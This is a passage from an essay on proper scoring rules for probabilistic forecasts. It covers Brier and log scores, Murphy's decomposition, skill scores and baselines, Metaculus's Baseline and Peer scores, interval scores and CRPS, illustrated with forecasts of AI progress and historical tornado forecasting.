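The tangent also shows why forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. If someone believes the probability is p but reports x, their expected score is p × S(x, YES) + (1 − p) × S(x, NO). Plotted against p, this is the tangent at x. The tangent never rises above the curve, so they can't expect more than G(p), the score they would expect from reporting p. Conversely, every proper rule has a convex G, because G(p) is the height of the highest such line at p, and the maximum of a family of straight lines is always convex.

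Convexity also means that better information improves the expected score. Suppose a forecaster puts 30% on an event and is considering further research. They think the research has a 30% chance of moving them to 80% and a 70% chance of moving them to about 8.6%. Weighted by those chances, the new probabilities must average 30%, because otherwise the forecaster should already have changed their forecast. Their expected score is G(0.3) without the research and 0.3 × G(0.8) + 0.7 × G(0.086) with it. The second value is higher because it lies on a straight line between two points of the convex curve, above G(0.3). Under the Brier score, the gain is the average squared distance between the new probability and the old one, about 0.107 here.

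In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) state the general result that if two people start from the same beliefs and one has all the other's information and more, the better informed one expects at least as good a score under any strictly proper rule. Their expected scores are equal only if the extra information never changes the forecast. This holds on average, and the better informed person can easily score worse over a handful of questions.

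Here, one forecaster is "better informed" than another if the first could imitate the second by adding suitable random noise to their own forecasts. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, calls the first forecaster sufficient for the second. If both are calibrated, the sufficient one scores at least as well. If they aren't calibrated, or if each knows things the other doesn't, the theory gives no general ranking.

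Which of two forecasters scores better can depend on which proper scoring rule is used. Suppose half of 100 questions come true. One forecaster says 80% or 20% on each and is calibrated. Another knows the answer to 32 of them, says 0% or 100% on those, and says 50% on the other 68. The first has the better Brier score (0.16 against 0.17), and the second has the better base-2 log score (−0.68 against −0.72). Adding more questions like these wouldn't make the two rules agree. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data.

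### Murphy's split, and three forecasters

The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to divide the average Brier score into three parts. Group the questions by the probability the forecaster stated, and note how often the answer was YES in each group and over all the questions. Then

average Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in its group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is large when a forecaster has separated the questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no. Uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the overall frequency, so it depends only on the questions.

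Suppose 30 out of 100 questions come true. Forecaster A says 30% every time. A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate likely questions from unlikely ones, so A's Brier score is just the uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Forecaster B says 80% on 30 questions, of which 24 come true, and about 8.6% on the other 70, of which 6 do. B is also perfectly calibrated, but the rates in B's two groups are far from the overall 30%, so discrimination is 0.3 × 0.5² + 0.7 × 0.214² = 0.107, and B's Brier score is about 0.21 − 0.107 = 0.103.

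If B had sorted the questions the same way but said 100% and 0%, discrimination would be unchanged and the calibration error would be 0.017. B's score would rise to 0.12, which is still much better than A's. Under the Brier score, an overconfident forecaster who can separate likely events from unlikely ones may therefore beat a calibrated forecaster who can't.

Now add forecaster C, who answers 100 different questions, all trivial, and says 99% to each. All of them come true.

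| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.107 | 0.21 | 0.103 |
| B, rounded to 100% and 0% | 0.017 | 0.107 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |

C's score is about a thousand times better than B's, even though C discriminated no more than A did. The whole difference comes from the uncertainty column, which depends on the questions. If A and B had answered C's questions, they would also have said about 99% and scored about 0.0001. C believed 99% and had no reason under the rule to say anything else, because a proper rule rewards honest forecasts whether or not they are informative.

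Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Comparing B with C would require a baseline for each set of questions, or control over who chooses the questions.

Murphy's split needs several questions in each group. If someone gives 100 slightly different probabilities to 100 questions, each group contains one question and has a frequency of 0% or 100%, so the formula gives perfect discrimination even if the probabilities were random. Grouping nearby probabilities avoids this, but then the three parts no longer add up exactly. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) offers a version that does add up, which measures calibration error as the difference in score between the original forecasts and a recalibrated copy. Bröcker showed that every strictly proper score, including the log score, splits into the same three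 parts.

### Near 0% and 100%

The Brier and log scores differ most when a forecaster gives a tiny probability to something that then happens.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −3.3 |
| 1% | 0.980 | −6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −10.0 |
| 0% | 1 | −∞ |

If an event happens, having forecast it at 0.1% instead of 1% adds 0.018 to the Brier penalty and more than three bits to the log penalty. A forecast that is certain and wrong gets a Brier penalty of 1, which better forecasts on other questions can offset, but its log penalty is infinite, so the average can never recover. The rounded version of B makes twelve such mistakes and has a respectable Brier score but an infinitely bad log score.

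*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes that the Brier score, on average, penalizes a forecast equally for being too high or too low by the same amount. If the true chance is 1%, forecasts of 0% and 2% do equally well on average. Serafini and colleagues consider a true chance of 0.1%, comparable to model estimates for a large earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila shortly before one struck. In that case, a forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.2%, even though a reader might well consider 0.3% a good attempt and 0% a terrible one.

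*The problem with the Brier score* concludes from cases like this that the Brier score encourages forecasts of zero and shouldn't decide which of two forecasts is better. The first claim is overstated, because someone who believes 0.1% still does best, on average, by saying 0.1%. But saying zero would worsen their average score by only 0.000001 per question, so they have almost no incentive to think carefully about rare events. The second claim is fair for rare events, because the forecasts people compare are nearly always imperfect.

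Which errors matter depends on what people will do with the forecast. Someone might take a precaution only if the probability is above some threshold, set by how much the precaution costs and how much it would save. A wrong forecast then hurts only if it falls on the wrong side of that threshold. Gneiting and Raftery describe the statistician Mark Schervish's result that a proper score for yes-or-no questions is a weighted sum of these losses over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.1% counts about 250 times as much as one of 50%. The log score therefore suits questions about rare disasters, where a decision may depend on whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. For ordinary questions I see little harm in the Brier score, which doesn't let one careless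 forecast of zero ruin a long record.

Putting a floor under the log score removes the infinite penalty but breaks propriety, a problem the Brier score avoids because it needs no floor. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, shows how propriety fails with a floor of 0.001, which treats any lower probability as 0.1%. Someone who thinks an event has a 0.05% chance gets the same score for saying 0.05% or 0% if it happens, and a slightly better score for saying 0% if it doesn't. With that floor, forecasting 0% has a better expected score than reporting one's actual belief whenever that belief is below about 0.27%.

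### Which rule best rewards research

A proper rule gives people who have done their research a reason to report what they found, but it may not pay them enough to do the research in the first place. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) stresses that proper rules differ in how strongly they encourage research. Doubling all payments doubles every incentive, so comparing rules this way only makes sense under some limit on payments.

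Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, require every payment to lie between 0 and 1. A forecaster starts from a known prior probability and either does a fixed piece of research or doesn't. The rule that makes research most worthwhile has a V-shaped curve G with its tip at the prior. For a prior of 30%, one such rule works like this:

- a report above 30% earns 1 after a YES and nothing after a NO;
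- a report below 30% earns 3/7 after a NO and nothing after a YES.

Under the V-shaped rule, someone who knows only the prior expects to score 0.30 whichever side they choose. B would average 0.24 + 0.64 × 3/7, or 0.514, so B's knowledge is worth 0.214 a question. If we rewrite the Brier score as 1 − (x − y)², so that higher is better, A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.897. The same knowledge is then worth 0.107, exactly half as much. The ratio is larger for small discoveries. Research that is equally likely to move a forecaster from 30% to 29% or to 31% is worth about 70 times as much under the V-shaped rule as under the Brier score.

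The V-shaped rule would also remove most of C's advantage. With its tip at 99%, it would give C a score of about 0.01 for each trivial question, compared with 0.9999 under the Brier rule.

The rule is a poor way to measure forecasts, though, because it gives a report of 31% the same score as a report of 95%. It is therefore proper but not strictly proper. The hit rate has the same defect if we count a forecast as right whenever it was on the correct side of 50%. Its curve is also V-shaped, with the tip at 50% whatever the prior. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule makes the result strictly proper, with almost no downside.

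Someone also has to know the prior. If nobody does, the Brier score is a reasonable choice. Li and colleagues show that it can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule for a known prior, but stays within a constant factor of the best rule that doesn't use a prior.

In Neyman's model, an expert estimates how often a biased coin lands heads. The expert starts out thinking every bias equally likely and can flip the coin as often as they want, at a fixed price per flip. They then report a probability, which a scoring rule grades against one further flip. Weather forecasters face a similar choice, because each extra computer simulation takes about the same amount of computing and improves the forecast a little. A V-shaped rule does badly here because the expert can stop flipping once it is clear which side of the V's tip the coin's bias is on.

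Neyman scales the rules so that an ignorant expert expects a score of 0 and a perfect one expects 1, then derives an index proportional to the error that remains when flips are cheap. For the average absolute error, the best possible rule has an index of 0.253, the log score 0.260 and the Brier score 0.279. Experts paid by the Brier score would therefore have errors about 7% larger than those paid by the log score. The error shrinks only with the fourth root of the payments, so halving it would take payments sixteen times as large, and making up the 7% would take payments about a third larger.

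The ranking of scoring rules depends on which errors matter. If large errors matter much more than small ones, the Brier score does better than the log score. When the aim is to minimize the sixteenth power of the error, the Brier score is within 0.1% of the best possible, while the log score is about 2% short of it.

These results assume that forecasters care only about their average score. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success. The analyst earns 100 × [1 − (x − y)²], a form of the Brier score in which x is the forecast and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Saying 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Saying 50% pays 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will say 50%, so the Brier score is no longer proper for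 that analyst. Pundits who care more about avoiding one embarrassing miss than about having a good average have the same reason to say 50%.

If the designer knows how risk-averse the analyst is, Liu and Saona show that the payments can be corrected for it, and the rule that best rewards research again has a kink at the prior. If the designer doesn't know, fixed payments can generally reveal only which outcome the analyst thinks more likely. One remedy is to reward the analyst with a better or worse chance of winning a single fixed prize, because anyone who wants the prize wants the best chance of winning it, however they feel about risk.

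Questions that stay open for a long time raise another difficulty, because the forecaster has to keep working on them. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) proves that, under some conditions, a contract that can change over time gets more effort from a forecaster than any static scoring rule. These conditions include noisy evidence and beliefs that drift only slowly when there is no news.

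## Base rates and other benchmarks

Weather forecasters ran into the trouble with easy questions decades before anyone proposed the Brier score. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of a three-month trial of tornado forecasting. For each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day, he had forecast whether conditions favored a tornado. He reported success rates above 95%. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the counts for the whole trial:

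| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680) out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

Finley's forecasts were still useful. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of the others. He caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have caught none. The hit rate doesn't reflect this because it gives an easy "no tornado" as much credit as a hard "tornado", which Gilbert called a "serious fallacy".

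Gilbert's remedy was to deduct the hits that luck would produce. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, he could have expected about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits. On 123 occasions, a tornado was forecast, occurred, or both. Gilbert subtracted 1.8 from both Finley's 28 hits and the 123 occasions, which gave a score of 26.2/121.2, or 0.22. A perfect forecaster would score 1.

### Skill scores

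A skill score measures a forecaster's improvement over a baseline:

skill = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) describes the skill score as the gain from using one forecasting system over another, the baseline, as a share of the gain from forecasting perfectly. Matching the baseline gives 0, and doing worse gives a negative number. Because a perfect Brier score is 0, the Brier skill score is 1 − (forecaster's score)/(baseline's score).

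The result depends heavily on the baseline. If we use the hit rate and compare Finley with someone who always said "no tornado", his skill is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle compared him with someone who made the same number of tornado forecasts at random, and got +0.36. Doolittle didn't claim his figure had any scientific value, because it combines two very different kinds of forecast.

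Probabilities give a fairer picture. Suppose Finley had said 28% wherever he forecast a tornado and 0.9% everywhere else. His Brier score would have been 0.0153, against 0.0179 for someone who said 1.8% every time, so his skill score would have been 0.14. Both sets of forecasts use frequencies that nobody knew until the trial was over. H. H. Clayton objected to such hindsight in 1889 and wanted the baseline to come from an earlier period. He also argued that forecasts have value only when they beat what anyone could achieve from well-known facts about the local climate.

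By Clayton's standard, forecaster C from the previous section, who said 99% to a hundred trivial questions, has a skill of 0 against a baseline that also gives 99%. Forecaster B has a skill of 0.51 against A's constant 30%. But against a coin flip, C gets 0.9996 and B only 0.59, so a skill score with the wrong baseline still favors the safe claims.

Using one average as the baseline for a mixed set of questions causes the same trouble. Hamill and Juras (2006) include the Brier skill score among measures that can misestimate skill. If everybody knows that 50 questions are 99% likely to resolve YES and another 50 are 1% likely, the average for the whole set will be about 50%. Someone who repeats what everybody knows then gets a Brier skill score of about 0.96 against that average, so each question needs its own baseline.

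### Credit in bits

With the log score we can subtract the baseline's score and leave it at that. If p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and b is the probability the baseline gave to it, then

credit = log₂ p − log₂ b = log₂(p/b)

| Stated probability | Baseline | Credit if true | Credit if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | +0.015 bits | −1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | +0.985 bits | −5.64 |
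| 60% | 20% | +1.58 bits | −1.00 |

Measured against the base rate, a correct 99% claim about something that happens 98% of the time scores almost nothing, and it takes 69 such claims to make up for one miss. With a coin flip as the baseline, the same correct claim scores 67 times as much. The 60% claim, when it comes true, scores more than the 99% claim does against either baseline, although the forecaster was much less sure of it.

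The maximum score for a claim is log₂(1/b), where b is the baseline's probability for the claim. A forecaster gets it by being certain and right. For a claim with a baseline of 98%, the maximum is 0.03 bits. This maximum is Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure of information, with the baseline's probability in place of their logical probability.

Forecasters don't earn credit just for being bold. Suppose a forecaster says 60% when the baseline is 20%. The expected credit is 0.55 bits if 60% is the correct probability, but −0.48 bits if 20% is. The baseline's part of the formula doesn't depend on what the forecaster says, so the credit is a proper score, like the log score.

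Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, connect the log score to betting returns. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds from the baseline's probabilities, and a gambler splits all their money between YES and NO in proportion to their own probabilities. Their money is multiplied by p/b, and the credit in bits is the number of times it doubles. The 60% forecaster triples their money after a YES and loses half of it after a NO.

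*A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal* (Lawson, 2025), which a journal rejected after mixed reviews, suggests scoring an American weather forecasting contest this way. Morning runs of several computer models would set the baseline, and players would have 12 hours to improve on it. One advantage is that bits can be added across questions about temperature, wind and rain, even though these have different units. For AI, the same property would let us add up credit from questions about exam scores, company revenue and new laws.

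The baseline cancels out when two forecasters answer the same questions. If one gave 60% to what happened and the other gave 30%, the first scores one bit higher whatever the baseline is. The choice of baseline matters when forecasters have answered different questions, or when we want to know whether a forecaster knew anything that wasn't already common knowledge.

### Choosing a baseline for AI progress

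The simplest baseline is equal odds, or 50% for a yes-or-no question and 1/N for a question with N answers. It needs no data, but it depends on the question's wording. If a question lists eight companies that might have the best model next year, and only two have any chance, a forecaster who gives 50% to each of those two earns two bits for common knowledge. Equal odds also ignore that most questions about whether something will happen by a deadline resolve NO.

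Historical frequency, or the base rate, is harder to beat when there are many similar past cases. In AI there often aren't, and whoever picks the cases can get almost any number. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to deal with small samples, estimates the chance of a YES as (1 + past YESes)/(2 + past cases). For example, we can use it to estimate the chance that an AI able to do every office job will arrive next year. If we count from 1956, when a summer workshop gave the field its name, we have 70 years without such an AI, and the rule gives 1/72, or 1.4%. If we count from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, we have four years, and the rule gives 1/6, or 17%. With no past cases, it gives 50%, which is the same as assuming equal odds.

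A no-change baseline assumes that things will stay as they are. Meteorologists call it persistence. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson) describes it as a simple strategy that any forecasting system should improve upon. It can be quite hard to beat when forecasting whether a new AI treaty will pass, since in most years nothing passes. It is much too easy to beat when forecasting the best score on a benchmark, because a record can't fall, so anyone who predicts a rise will look skilled. The baseline also has to give change some probability. Otherwise, when a change happens, a forecaster who gave it any chance at all gets infinite credit.

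Extrapolating a trend avoids that weakness, but there are many ways to do it. Suppose the best score on an exam rose from 10% to 20% in a year. Adding ten points a year gives 40% two years later, while doubling every year gives 80%, then an impossible 160% the year after. A new exam has only a few past scores, so both trends fit. A forecaster who wants to look insightful can wait for the result and then compare their forecast with the trend that missed it.

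The crowd's forecast is the benchmark closest to what informativeness means, because it records what people already expected. It also reflects news that no formula would include. How hard it is to beat varies by subject. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. But a crowd can be small or slow, and someone who reads the news an hour before everyone else will earn credit against it. An expert whose knowledge everyone has already absorbed will earn none. That is fair if we want to know what the expert added, but it doesn't mean the expert is unreliable.

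The choice of baseline can change whether a forecast looks good or bad. The forecaster gave the claim about Humanity's Last Exam a 20% chance, and it turned out false. Suppose a no-change baseline, with a little room for surprises, gave it 2%, and extrapolating from earlier exams gave it 40%. The forecast would then score worse than the first baseline and better than the second.

| Baseline | Baseline's probability of YES | Credit after the actual NO | Credit if it had been YES |
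|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2% | −0.29 bits | +3.32 bits |
| Trend | 40% | +0.42 bits | −1.00 bits |

Because the answer was NO, the forecaster's 20% scored worse than the no-change baseline, which expected less AI progress, and better than the trend baseline, which expected more. If the answer had been YES, the forecast would have scored better than the no-change baseline and worse than the trend. Anyone allowed to choose the baseline afterwards can therefore make the forecast look successful in either case.

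No scoring formula can determine which baseline is right. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that, for a wide class of scores, a proper score can't give the same expected result to every forecaster who knows nothing. Someone who always says 50% and someone who always says 10% are equally ignorant but will score differently, so no single score represents knowing nothing. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best uninformed strategy. For AI, I would use the crowd's forecast where a decent one exists. Otherwise, I would publish the credit against both a trend and a base rate, and write down the rules for both before the forecasts come in.

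### Metaculus's two scores

Metaculus uses both an equal-odds baseline and a crowd baseline. Its Baseline score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × log₂(p/0.5), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. This is 100 times the credit in bits against a coin flip. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 80% scores +68 if the answer is YES and −132 if it is NO. The site doesn't accept forecasts above 99.9% or below 0.1%, so scores range from −897 to +99.9.

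For a question with N options, the baseline probability is 1/N, and Metaculus rescales the score so that a perfect forecast still gets 100. A perfect forecast on a question with eight options therefore earns the same 100 points as one on a question with two, even though it gains three bits over the baseline instead of one.

Safe claims do very well under the Baseline score, where saying 99% to something obvious earns 99 points. Even a forecaster who knows nothing about a question can gain from knowing how questions usually turn out. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, an analysis of the site's yes-or-no questions up to April 2023, found that 34% had resolved YES. Someone who said 34% to all of them would have averaged about 7.5 points. Forecasters' actual average Baseline score on yes-or-no questions was 13 as of November 2023. The comparison is rough, because forecasters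 get 0 for the time before their first forecast on a question.

The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each of the others', using natural logarithms. If everyone says 99%, everyone gets 0, so a safe claim that everyone makes earns no points. The Peer scores on any question add up to 0, and each depends on who else took part, so +20 among experts is a better result than +20 among beginners.

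Averaging the differences in log scores is the same as using the geometric mean of the other forecasters' probabilities as the baseline. This baseline is easier to beat than the crowd's forecast. Suppose three people say 90%, 90% and 10%. A fourth person who knows nothing about the question and says 63%, the ordinary average, gets +38 after a YES and +57 after a NO. Forecasting the others' average can never give a negative Peer score. Similarly, Metaculus's combined forecast, the Community Prediction, has a positive Peer score because it is better than most of the individual forecasts that go into it.

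Copying the crowd therefore earns points under both scores. When Metaculus introduced them, its Baseline leaderboard added up each person's points over all questions, and a reader asked whether someone could collect endless points by always predicting the site's average. Metaculus agreed that a copier would score highly, but pointed out that it hides this average, the Community Prediction, for a while after some questions open. The older Relative score, which these two replaced, compared each forecaster with the median of the others, so copying that median earned no points.

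### How the crowd did on AI questions

In 2023 Metaculus checked its record on all resolved AI questions, of which 64 were yes-or-no questions and 88 asked for a number or a date. It scored the 88 with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the combined forecast away from 50%.

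| | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| Numbers and dates | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The community's results convert to skill scores of 0.17 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.44 on the others. Metaculus published the results to answer a claim that the community's AI forecasts were "near chance". That claim relied on a score of 0.237 from a smaller set of questions.

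As part of its defense, Metaculus ran a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, and found that the crowd would still score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. AI questions may simply be hard. But the simulation tests calibration, and a crowd can pass it by keeping its probabilities close to 50%. The Metaculus Journal explored a similar test, comparing a forecaster's Brier score with the score they would expect if their own probabilities were correct. It noted that someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on both and appears flawless.

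Replacing the coin flip with a historical frequency gives a more useful test. The analysis of questions up to April 2023 did this by applying Laplace's rule to earlier questions in the same categories. On AI questions this baseline scored 0.248, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, while the community scored 0.210, for a skill of about 0.15. Over all topics the baseline scored 0.247 and the community 0.127, for a skill of about 0.49. The community's figures cover somewhat more questions than the baseline's. The community therefore knew something about AI, but its skill relative to this simple rule was about a third of its skill over all topics.

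Laplace's rule was a weak benchmark. A forecaster who knew in advance that 34% of all the questions would resolve YES, and said 34% each time, would have scored about 0.224, much better than the rule's 0.247. Clayton complained about this advantage of hindsight.

The result also depends on when forecasts are scored. The community's score on AI questions was 0.226 a tenth of the way through a question's life, compared with 0.210 over the whole life. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* includes an exchange about two site-wide scores, 0.126 and 0.092. The lower one counted only the forecasts standing when questions resolved, by which time the answer was often obvious. A forecast and its baseline have to come from the same moment, or the forecaster gets credit for newer information.

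These figures are dated, since most of the questions predate today's AI systems. Metaculus's more recent work compares AI forecasters with people, on all topics together. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a ranking in which the AI model GPT-4o has a score of 0, and reports that AI systems were close to the accuracy of the Community Prediction but behind professional forecasters. Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best model at the time, with a score of 19.5. A fixed model is a convenient baseline because it can't change in response to the contest, although it gets easier to beat every year. A current model may be more suitable for judging people, since anybody can now ask one for a probability and matching its answer no longer takes special insight.

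### When a skill score rewards misreporting

Dividing a proper score by the baseline's score can make it improper. Suppose we calculate skill separately for each question, as 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the baseline's. A 20% baseline has a Brier score of 0.64 after a YES and 0.04 after a NO, so the same error counts 16 times as much after a NO. A forecaster who believes 60% and reports it expects a skill of −2.75. Reporting 8.6% would maximize that forecaster's expected skill, at +0.14.

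Murphy found in 1973 that a skill score for individual forecasts may encourage a considerable amount of misreporting. A collective version, which divides the total score for a whole set of forecasts by the baseline's total, encourages much less. With 100 or more forecasts it is very nearly proper, because a single answer has little effect on the baseline's total. Gneiting and Raftery confirm that the gain from misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, but they reject a later claim that the Brier skill score is proper.

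The usual reply is to fix the baseline in advance. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that the skill score stays proper if the base rate b comes from other data and we divide by the constant b(1 − b). If b is the frequency among the questions being scored, the skill score isn't proper, except in the limit of a very large sample. But fixing b isn't enough. In the example above, the baseline was 20% from the start, and the problem was that we divided by a number that depended on the answer. Credit in bits avoids this because it subtracts the baseline's score instead of dividing by it.

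The weight of each day also needs to be fixed in advance. Metaculus averages its scores over the time a question is open, and one of its examples is whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. This question can resolve YES at any time but can resolve NO only at the end. If the average stopped at a landing, people could gain by forecasting nearly 100% in the early years and lowering their forecast later, because a landing would shorten the average and give the early days more weight. Metaculus therefore keeps counting until the scheduled closing date and enters a score of 0 for every day after the landing, so even someone who correctly predicted an early landing can get a small score.

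## Scoring ranges and arrival dates

Forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone are usually a single year or a range of years. Counting hits favors safe claims here too, because a wide enough range will nearly always include the right year, while a single-year forecast will nearly always be wrong. Proper scores for dates and numbers avoid this by penalizing wide ranges as well as misses.

### The interval score

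The interval score needs only the two ends of a range and the confidence that goes with it. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend it for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, which research teams often published as ranges. If a forecaster is 1 − α sure that the answer lies between l and u, then

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × miss

For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so the score is the range's width plus 20 times the miss, and lower scores are better. The miss is the distance from the answer to the nearer end of the range, or zero if the answer falls inside.

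| Year the event comes | Range 2028–2034 | Range 2027–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 6 | 73 |
| 2037 | 66 | 73 |
| 2040 | 126 | 73 |

The wide range has the better hit rate, with three out of three against one out of three for the narrow range. But the narrow range has the better interval score when the arrival date is 2031, and also when it is 2037, a miss of three years. The wide range scores better only if the narrow one misses by more than 3.35 years. The wide range is safe, but it receives a 73-point penalty in every case. A range of 2028–2040 would have received a 12-point penalty in all three.

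The multiplier of 20 makes the score proper. Moving the late end of the range out by a year adds one point to the penalty for certain and removes about 20 if the event comes later still, so it is worth doing if the chance of a later arrival is above 1 in 20. The same goes for the early end. The best range therefore leaves a 5% chance on each side, which makes it a 90% range. Yaniv and Foster's formula for what listeners like is not proper, and it can give a better score to a range that the forecaster knows is wrong.

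The range 2027–2100 is the right answer for a forecaster who sees a 5% chance that the event comes after 2100. If a forecaster puts only 1% on anything after 2060, extending the range past 2060 loses one point per added year and gains back at most a fifth of a point on average.

### As sharp as calibration allows

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) states the general aim as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Among forecasters whose ranges contain the truth about as often as stated, such as 90% of the time for 90% ranges, we should prefer the one with the narrowest ranges.

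"Probabilistic Forecasts, Calibration and Sharpness" uses a simulation to show why calibration isn't enough. 10,000 times, a computer drew a "state of the atmosphere" from a bell curve, then drew the outcome from another bell curve centered on that state. An ideal forecaster saw the state and gave the correct curve. A climatological forecaster ignored it and gave the long-run distribution of outcomes every time. Both passed the usual calibration check, which tests whether outcomes fall in each slice of the forecast distribution as often as they should. Two other forecasters, whose individual forecasts had errors built in, also passed.

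The ideal forecaster's 90% ranges in this setup are 3.3 units wide, and the climatological forecaster's are 4.7. Their average interval scores are 4.1 and 5.8, so the score shows the difference that the calibration check did not show.

People often praise AI forecasts for their calibration alone. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which 352 experts gave 90% ranges for when AI would reach various milestones. They had been wrong only once, about the video game *Angry Birds*, and the essay calls their accuracy "mind-boggling". We would also need to know how wide the ranges were to judge how impressive this is.

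### Scoring a whole distribution

A 90% range leaves out a lot of what a forecaster believes. Under the interval score, a range of 2028–2034 gets the same 6 points whether the event comes in 2028, 2031 or 2034. Forecasters can say more by giving several ranges, or a probability for every year.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades all of it at once. It turns a timeline into a series of yes-or-no questions ("Will it have happened by the end of 2027? By the end of 2028?") and adds up the Brier scores. Here is a forecaster who expected the event around 2029, when it does in fact happen in 2029:

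| By the end of | Stated chance | Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| 2028 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| 2029 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 2030 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2031 | 100% | Yes | 0 |

The total is 0.27, and lower is better. Someone who spread their probability evenly over the ten years from 2027 to 2036 would get 1.45. Someone who said "2031" with certainty would get 2, which is simply the error in years. In continuous time the sum becomes an integral,

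CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds

where F(s) is the stated chance of arrival by time s, t is when the event happened, and 1{s ≥ t} is 1 from that moment on and 0 before it. If a forecaster thinks the event may never happen, the integral needs an end date, because otherwise the penalty for that doubt would keep growing forever.

The log score depends only on the probability given to the year the event happened. The forecaster in the table gave 2029 a 30% chance and scores −1.7 bits. The even spread scores −3.3 bits, and certainty about 2031 scores minus infinity. For exact dates, the score uses the probability density (probability per unit of time), which can exceed 1, so the score can be positive. Measuring time in months instead of years lowers every score by 3.6 bits and leaves the gaps between forecasters unchanged. Metaculus adds a small uniform component to every density to prevent extreme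 scores.

Unlike the log score, CRPS gives credit for being close. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one centered on 60 and a sharper one centered on 80, when the true figure is 190. The forecast centered on 60 gets a slightly better log score, because its wider spread makes 190 a bit less implausible. The forecast centered on 80 does better on a weighted average of interval scores, which approximates CRPS, because it was nearer. If the count were hospital beds, the forecast of 80 would have led to better preparation. Choosing a score for AI timelines depends on a similar judgment. Somebody who planned for 2033 when the event came in 2035 was probably better prepared than somebody who planned for 2090, even if both gave 2035 the same 1%.

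A log score that counts anything within a year or two as correct is improper, meaning that forecasters can expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs. The US Centers for Disease Control used a similar, also improper, score in its flu forecasting contest until the 2018/2019 season. Suppose a forecaster thinks 2030, 2031 and 2032 are equally likely, and a miss by one year counts as correct. Reporting those beliefs honestly earns an average of −0.39 bits, while claiming to be certain of 2031 earns a perfect 0 whichever of the three years it is.

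Errors on long timelines can also dominate average CRPS and interval scores. Both scores are in years, so one 20-year error about when human-level AI will arrive outweighs 19 one-year errors about when AI will reach certain exam scores. Bracher and colleagues suggest looking at average scores separately for each forecast horizon.

### Claims with one end open

Many public claims about AI give only one end of a range, or neither.

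| Claim | When it can first come true | When it can first fail |
|---|---|---|
| "By 2030" (by the end of that year) | Any day | January 2031 |
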